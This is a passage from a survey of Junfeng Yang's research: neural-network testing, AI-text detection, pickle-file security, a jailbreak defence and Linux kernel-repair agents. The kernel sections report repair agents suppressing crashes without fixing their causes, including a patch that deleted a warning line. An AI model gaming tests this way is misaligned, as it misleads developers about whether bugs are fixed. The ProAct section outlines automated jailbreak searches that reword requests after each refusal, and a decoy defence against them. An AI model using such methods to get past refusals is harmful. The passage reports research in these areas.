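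F₁(*x*) + F₂(*x*) − λ₁F₃(*x*) + λ₂*n*(*x*),

where *x* is the image, each F is one network's confidence that it shows a car, and *n* is the output of the unused neuron. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set how much weight to give to changing the third network's answer and to activating the neuron. Suppose λ₁ is 1 and λ₂ is 0.1. If all three networks are 90% confident and the neuron's output is 0, the total is 0.9. If a change to the image leaves the first two at 80% and 85%, lowers the third to 30% and raises the neuron's output to 0.5, the total is 1.4.

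To find such a change, DeepXplore calculates the gradient, which measures how much a small change in each pixel affects the total. It adjusts the image in the direction that increases the total and repeats until the networks disagree. Training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the weights instead of the image.

Without limits, this search could produce images that no camera would take, so Pei and colleagues restricted each step. To simulate lighting changes, DeepXplore averages the gradient over the whole image and brightens or darkens every pixel by the same amount. It can also cover part of the image with one rectangle, to imitate something blocking the camera, or with several small black patches, to imitate dirt on the lens. In malicious Android apps, it can add entries to the file that declares an app's permissions and components, but not delete any, so the app keeps working.

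Yang and his coauthors tested DeepXplore on 15 networks, three for each of five datasets: handwritten digits, general photographs, driving video, PDF files and Android apps. For each network, DeepXplore started from 2,000 inputs and found between 789 and 2,000 on which the networks disagreed, at an average of about one per second on a laptop. One driving network correctly turned left on a road image but turned right, into the guardrail, when the image was slightly darker.

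Disagreement between networks is weaker evidence than a correct label. If all the networks make the same mistake, DeepXplore misses it. FiSC had the same weakness when it relied on fsck. Pei and colleagues thought shared mistakes were unlikely because most networks are built and trained independently. But networks for the same task are often trained on the same data, as the three driving networks were, so their errors are not fully independent.

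The researchers also used the generated inputs to improve networks. They added 100 generated images to the training data of three small digit-recognition networks, labelled each image by majority vote and trained for five more rounds. Accuracy rose by 1 to 3 percentage points more than when they added the same number of ordinary test images or adversarial images, which contain tiny changes designed to fool a network. In another experiment, they relabelled 30% of the nines in a training set as ones, and DeepXplore helped them identify 95.6% of the altered images. The unlearning paper had left the task of finding such data to others. However, the researchers had a clean network to compare with, which the victim of a real attack may not have.

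DeepXplore won a best paper award at SOSP, a leading conference on operating systems, and received considerable press attention. In *When AI Steers Us Astray* (*Scientific American*, 2018), Yang said that a network's mistakes can be hard to diagnose because developers often do not know how it reaches its decisions. He also said that earlier debugging tools could not determine whether they had checked every neuron. The magazine reported the accuracy gain as if it applied to the tested systems generally, but the retraining experiment covered only the three digit-recognition networks.

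### Critics of neuron coverage

Neuron coverage is a weak requirement because it counts a neuron as covered once a single input activates it. The DeepXplore paper illustrates the need for coverage with a network that tells faces from cars and mistakes a clown's red nose for part of a car. The error appears only when the neurons for "nose" and "red" are active together, but an ordinary face and a red car would cover both neurons without activating them together. With ten neurons, two inputs that each activate a different five give 100% coverage while testing only two of the 2^10 = 1,024 possible patterns of active and inactive neurons.

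Full coverage can also be easy to reach. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports that 25 random inputs can bring coverage to nearly 100% while leaving unusual cases untested. At a threshold of 0.75, Pei and colleagues had found that ten random inputs never covered more than 34% of any network. But in another of their experiments, which left out some layers with hard-to-activate neurons, DeepXplore reached 100% on the digit networks in under eight seconds, starting from nine images.

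Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues tested the measure directly in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020). They added a term that rewards coverage to standard methods for generating inputs that fool a network. Higher coverage led to fewer defects found, a bias towards certain predicted classes and images that looked less natural. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeated an earlier comparison with a larger model and more detailed images, and confirmed that methods guided by coverage were less effective than those that follow the gradient towards errors.

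The DeepXplore paper contains a possible reply, because it defends coverage as a way to find more diverse errors rather than more errors. On the digit networks, turning the coverage term on reduced the number of disagreements found in three runs from 871, 789 and 734 to 776, 680 and 658. Pei and colleagues argued that a raw count means little, since one can produce many near-copies of the same error. The argument is sensible, but their measure of diversity does not support it well. They measured how far the generated images were from the original image, not from one another, and this experiment allowed only changes in brightness, so a higher score mostly means a larger change in brightness. Coverage itself rose by only 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points.

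These results are evidence against the coverage term but not against the search for disagreement, which found errors without that term. Even so, most work on testing deep networks came to use neuron coverage or a variant of it, according to *RobOT* (2021). DeepGauge, for example, divides each neuron's range of outputs into sections and counts how many of them the tests reach. TensorFuzz, which researchers at Google Brain released in 2018, cites DeepXplore but drops the count of active neurons. It changes inputs at random and keeps a changed input if the network's activations are far enough from all those already recorded.

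Researchers have not agreed on a replacement for neuron coverage. One later proposal looks at how the outputs of a whole layer are distributed instead of counting individual neurons. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) in turn critically reviews that proposal.

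## Work on language models and coding agents, and public statements on AI

DeepXplore looked for errors by comparing networks with one another. To tell whether a person or a computer had written a text, Yang's group later compared the text with a large language model's rewrite of it. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to produce text from vast numbers of examples. When they rewrite a passage, they usually change a person's writing more than they change AI-written text. According to Yang, this is because AI-written text is already close to what the rewriting model would produce.

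### Detecting AI-written text

Raidar, which Yang published with Chengzhi Mao and two others in 2024, turned this observation into a detector. It gives a language model a text with an instruction such as "Refine this for me please" and counts the fewest character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn the original into the rewritten version. The similarity score is 1 minus that count divided by the length of the longer text. If the longer text has 500 characters and the count is 150, the score is 0.7. A simple classifier learns the cut-off above which Raidar labels a text as AI-written. Many other detectors need the probabilities a model assigns to each word, which companies often keep private, but Raidar needs only the model's rewritten text.

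The best cut-off varies by subject. Li, Hao and colleagues, again including Mao and Yang, addressed this problem in *Learning to Rewrite* (2024) by training the rewriting model to change human text as much as possible and leave AI text alone. A count of edits has no gradient to guide training, so they used the model's prediction error on each text instead. Training lowers the error on AI texts and raises it on human ones. Raising it without limit would ruin the model, so training skips every text already on the right side of a threshold.

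They collected 200 human-written paragraphs from each of 21 subjects, all from before ChatGPT's release, and had four language models produce a version of each. They scored each detector by the chance that it rates a random AI text as more AI-like than a random human one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. They also tested the detectors on M4, a collection that covers other subjects and language models.

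| Detector | The 21 subjects | M4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.671 | 0.641 |
| Ghostbuster | 0.705 | 0.389 |
| Llama model trained to classify directly | 0.977 | 0.143 |
| Raidar, with Llama rewriting | 0.797 | 0.693 |
| Learning to Rewrite | 0.901 | 0.656 |
| Learning to Rewrite, a quarter of the trainable weights | 0.832 | 0.740 |

The directly trained classifier did best on familiar material but far worse than guessing on M4, which supports the case for rewriting. But the version of Learning to Rewrite that scored 0.901 did worse than plain Raidar on M4. The smaller version beat Raidar by three to five points on both familiar material and M4, so the improvement on new material is modest. The method is also slow, averaging 13.5 seconds for a 120-word text.

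Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built on this idea in *Learn-to-Distance*, replacing the fixed count of edits with a distance measure that the detector learns. They reported relative improvements of 54% to 75% over the strongest earlier method, depending on which model wrote the text. Detection remains difficult. *DetectZoo* (2026), a toolkit that reruns published detectors, confirmed an earlier finding that text written by AI from scratch is the easiest kind to detect and human text rewritten by AI is the hardest. Li and colleagues' AI samples were the harder kind, produced with prompts such as "Make this text more casual and friendly".

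### Malicious files and jailbreaks

Training a large model is expensive, so many developers download one that someone else has trained. Many of these models come in pickle, a Python format in which the file is a small program that rebuilds the saved model. That program can call almost any Python function, so opening a malicious file can give an attacker control of the computer. Safer formats exist, such as SafeTensors, which holds only the model's weights. Even so, *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that 44.9% of the popular repositories on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, contained pickle files.

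Scanners look for functions on a list of dangerous ones, so they miss attacks that use other functions. PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, has a restricted loader that permits only a fixed list of safe functions. This is more secure but blocks many harmless models. Of 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, 219 had at least one model that the loader would block. One library, flair, turns the protection off so that its models will load.

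PickleBall analyses each library's source code to list the types of object its models contain and the functions needed to rebuild them, then permits only those when a file loads. Kellas and colleagues tested it on 252 harmless models and 84 malicious ones, some real and some made for the test. It rejected every malicious model but loaded only 79.8% of the harmless ones, and it added about 2.6% to loading time. PickleBall does not rule out attacks that use only permitted functions, though these are harder to carry out.

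ProAct defends language models against jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to give harmful answers it would normally refuse. Some attackers automate the search for such prompts with a second model, which rewords the request after each refusal. Refusals can help the attacking program by showing which wordings fail. *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 12% of the attacks that eventually got past a filter did so on the first attempt. When the model refuses, ProAct sends back a harmless decoy that looks like a harmful answer. If the attacking program classifies the decoy as a success, it stops searching.

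Zhao and colleagues tried four attack methods on six models with four sets of harmful requests. ProAct lowered the attacks' average success rate by between 11 and 61 percentage points, depending on the model. The smallest reduction was on GPT-5-mini, which already resisted most attacks. The widely quoted reduction of "up to 94%" comes from the best single case, in which the rate fell from 94% to zero. In one of the worst cases, the success rate of an attack spread over several turns of conversation fell only from 95% to 80%.

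ProAct does nothing if the model answers a harmful request straight away, because only a refusal triggers it. It also works by deception, so an honest user whose harmless question the model wrongly refuses might get a decoy instead of a plain refusal. The researchers found no loss of usefulness, but they measured this by testing how well the model followed instructions such as keeping to a word limit, which it has little reason to refuse. Yang's group also studies attacks on models to find out where existing safeguards fail.

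### Repairing the Linux kernel

FiSC and eXplode found bugs in Linux for its developers to fix. Finding bugs has since become much easier. Syzkaller, an open-source tool, sends the kernel automatically generated requests until it crashes, and it has reported more than 6,000 crashes that developers later fixed. Yang now works on automating the repairs with his Columbia colleague Baishakhi Ray and engineers at Google. Their first collection of tests came with *KGym* (2024), a platform that builds and runs kernels at scale. The language models of the time did poorly on the tests.

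In *kAgent*, Mathai, Huang and colleagues (2025) built an agent to fix kernel crashes. An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps using tools. kAgent, which the group first called CrashFixer, imitates how a kernel developer works. It uses the crash report, the source code and a log of which functions ran to write several hypotheses about the cause, each with a plan for a fix, and ranks them against the evidence. It then writes candidate patches and discards those that do not compile, a check that takes two or three seconds. It builds a kernel with the patch that best fits the hypothesis and runs the program that caused the crash. If the kernel crashes again, kAgent uses the result in forming its next hypothesis.

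A full log can have 100,000 entries, too many for the model to read. The group's tool keeps only the crashed thread's entries from around the time of the crash, 12 on average. For 127 of 255 bugs, these entries included every function that the developers later changed. Keeping the thread's whole log would have raised the number only to 137.

On 279 bugs, kAgent stopped about 65% of the crashes when the researchers told it which file to repair, and 54.5% when it had to find the file itself. The second figure is less certain because it counts as repaired 142 crashes whose fix was in a single file, but the paper's table gives 142 as the number of files that kAgent located correctly.

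A patch can also stop a crash without fixing the bug. When the researchers checked 79 of the successful patches by hand, 26 were equivalent to the developers' own and 12 addressed the right cause imperfectly. The other 41 were wrong because they changed or removed something the kernel was supposed to do. One removed a warning by deleting the line that issued it.

Another weakness of a fixed set of bugs is that a model may have seen the published fixes during training. To address this, *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (Huang, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) introduced Live-kBench, which collects newly reported bugs every week. Its first edition has 534 bugs, reported between April 2024 and December 2025. Live-kBench runs the crashing program 25 times on each patched kernel, then has a language model vote nine times on whether the patch matches the developer's. The model's judgments agreed with those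 of human reviewers about 90% of the time.

The best model in their tests, Claude Opus 4.5, stopped 74% of the crashes but matched the developer's fix in only 20% of cases. A correct patch can differ from the developer's, so the true success rate is between the two figures. Newer models may do better.

The test of whether models benefit from having trained on old fixes showed a smaller effect than the paper's headline figure suggests. Gemini 3 Pro matched 16.7% of the developers' fixes from before the end of its training data and 13.6% of later ones. The headline figure of "up to 25%" is a relative difference, and comes from counting a bug as solved if any of ten attempts matched (33.0% against 26.3%). Huang and colleagues checked that the earlier and later bugs were similar in size and came from similar parts of the kernel. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did better on the earlier bugs, by two percentage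 points. Some memorisation is likely, but gaps this small could be partly chance.

Letting an agent test its patches before submitting them had a larger effect on crashes, raising the share stopped from 58% to 75%, but the share of patches that matched the developer's stayed at 15%. The feedback shows only whether the kernel still crashes, so an agent can pass the test by suppressing the crash without fixing its cause.

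Live-kBench also tested kAgent, under its old name. Given the right file and the same underlying model, kAgent stopped 68.8% of crashes, while mini-SWE-agent, a general tool that simply issues commands to the computer, stopped 69.4%. The kernel-specific steps that had helped older models gave no visible advantage with a newer one.

### Removing needless code

Agents often reach a working patch after several failed attempts and leave pieces of those attempts behind. Mathai, Maniatis and colleagues (2026), in *TRIM*, give the example of a memory leak in Linux for which an agent changed 21 lines in five places. Only three of the lines were necessary, and they were the same ones the human developer had changed. The researchers call the rest "CodeSlop" and define it as

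CodeSlop = length of the agent's patch − length of the shortest working patch obtainable by deleting parts of it.

Trying every combination of five changes would take up to 2^5 = 32 tests, and the number doubles with each further change. TRIM needs fewer tests because it uses the record of how the agent worked. It groups the edits by attempt, removes one group at a time and reruns the tests. If they still pass and the patch is shorter, the group stays out. TRIM then does the same with the edits grouped by file, and finally with single edits. In the memory-leak example, it could remove the first two attempts entirely and then two of the three edits in the last. The full version repeats each stage until no more removals succeed.

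On Live-kBench, TRIM shortened the patches of four agents by 17.9% to 32.9%. The paper calls this a reduction in CodeSlop, but the percentages are shares of the whole patch, because the length of the shortest working patch is unknown. Asking a language model to trim the patches removed much less, and in 3.8% to 44.9% of cases the result was invalid or longer than before. Delta debugging, a method from the 1990s that searches for a minimal set of changes without using their history, did about as well as TRIM but needed twice as many tests, each of which takes about half an hour for Linux.

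On SWE-bench, 327 of 330 trimmed patches still passed hidden tests that TRIM had not used, and 18 became identical to the developer's fix. However, TRIM can remove a necessary edit if the tests it relies on don't cover what that edit does. In the Linux experiments, the test was again whether the kernel crashed, so TRIM could remove an edit that prevented some other fault. In practice, the share of patches judged equivalent to the developer's fell by about one percentage point at most.

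Yang's recent work also includes *Radshield*, software that protects ordinary computer chips in space from radiation. It checks for small rises in electric current, a sign of a short circuit, and runs computations twice to catch corrupted results (Wang, Winetraub and colleagues, 2026). It runs on NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars, where it protects an autonomous navigation algorithm.

### Public statements on AI

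Yang's public statements about AI are mostly about making it work reliably. He describes his aim as creating techniques "to make AI and software systems more reliable and secure", and his 2018 comments to *Scientific American* were on the same theme. He also asks people who want to join his group to send him "a human-written email". He appears to have made no public statement on alignment (whether AI systems pursue the goals people intend), the risk of human extinction, or regulation.

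Others describe him in broader terms. The ACM, for example, used the phrase "trustworthy software and AI systems" in his Fellow citation. Some of his papers discuss risks, but he and his coauthors share responsibility for the wording. The Live-kBench paper warns that people could misuse more capable tools for changing code if they apply them without safeguards. It encourages responsible use and says the benchmark itself poses little risk. The ProAct paper's societal impact statement mentions only benefits.

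In September 2026, Columbia Engineering (2026) interviewed Suman Jana, who worked with Yang on DeepXplore, and Vishal Misra, the school's vice dean of AI, for *Columbia Experts Urge Calm Amid AI Panic*. Jana called recent claims that AI could cause extinction "highly speculative". He thought it more plausible that AI would make human conflict much worse, by intensifying cyberattacks or malicious biological research, than that it would "independently just decide to kill everyone". Yang has not publicly endorsed or disputed Jana's views.
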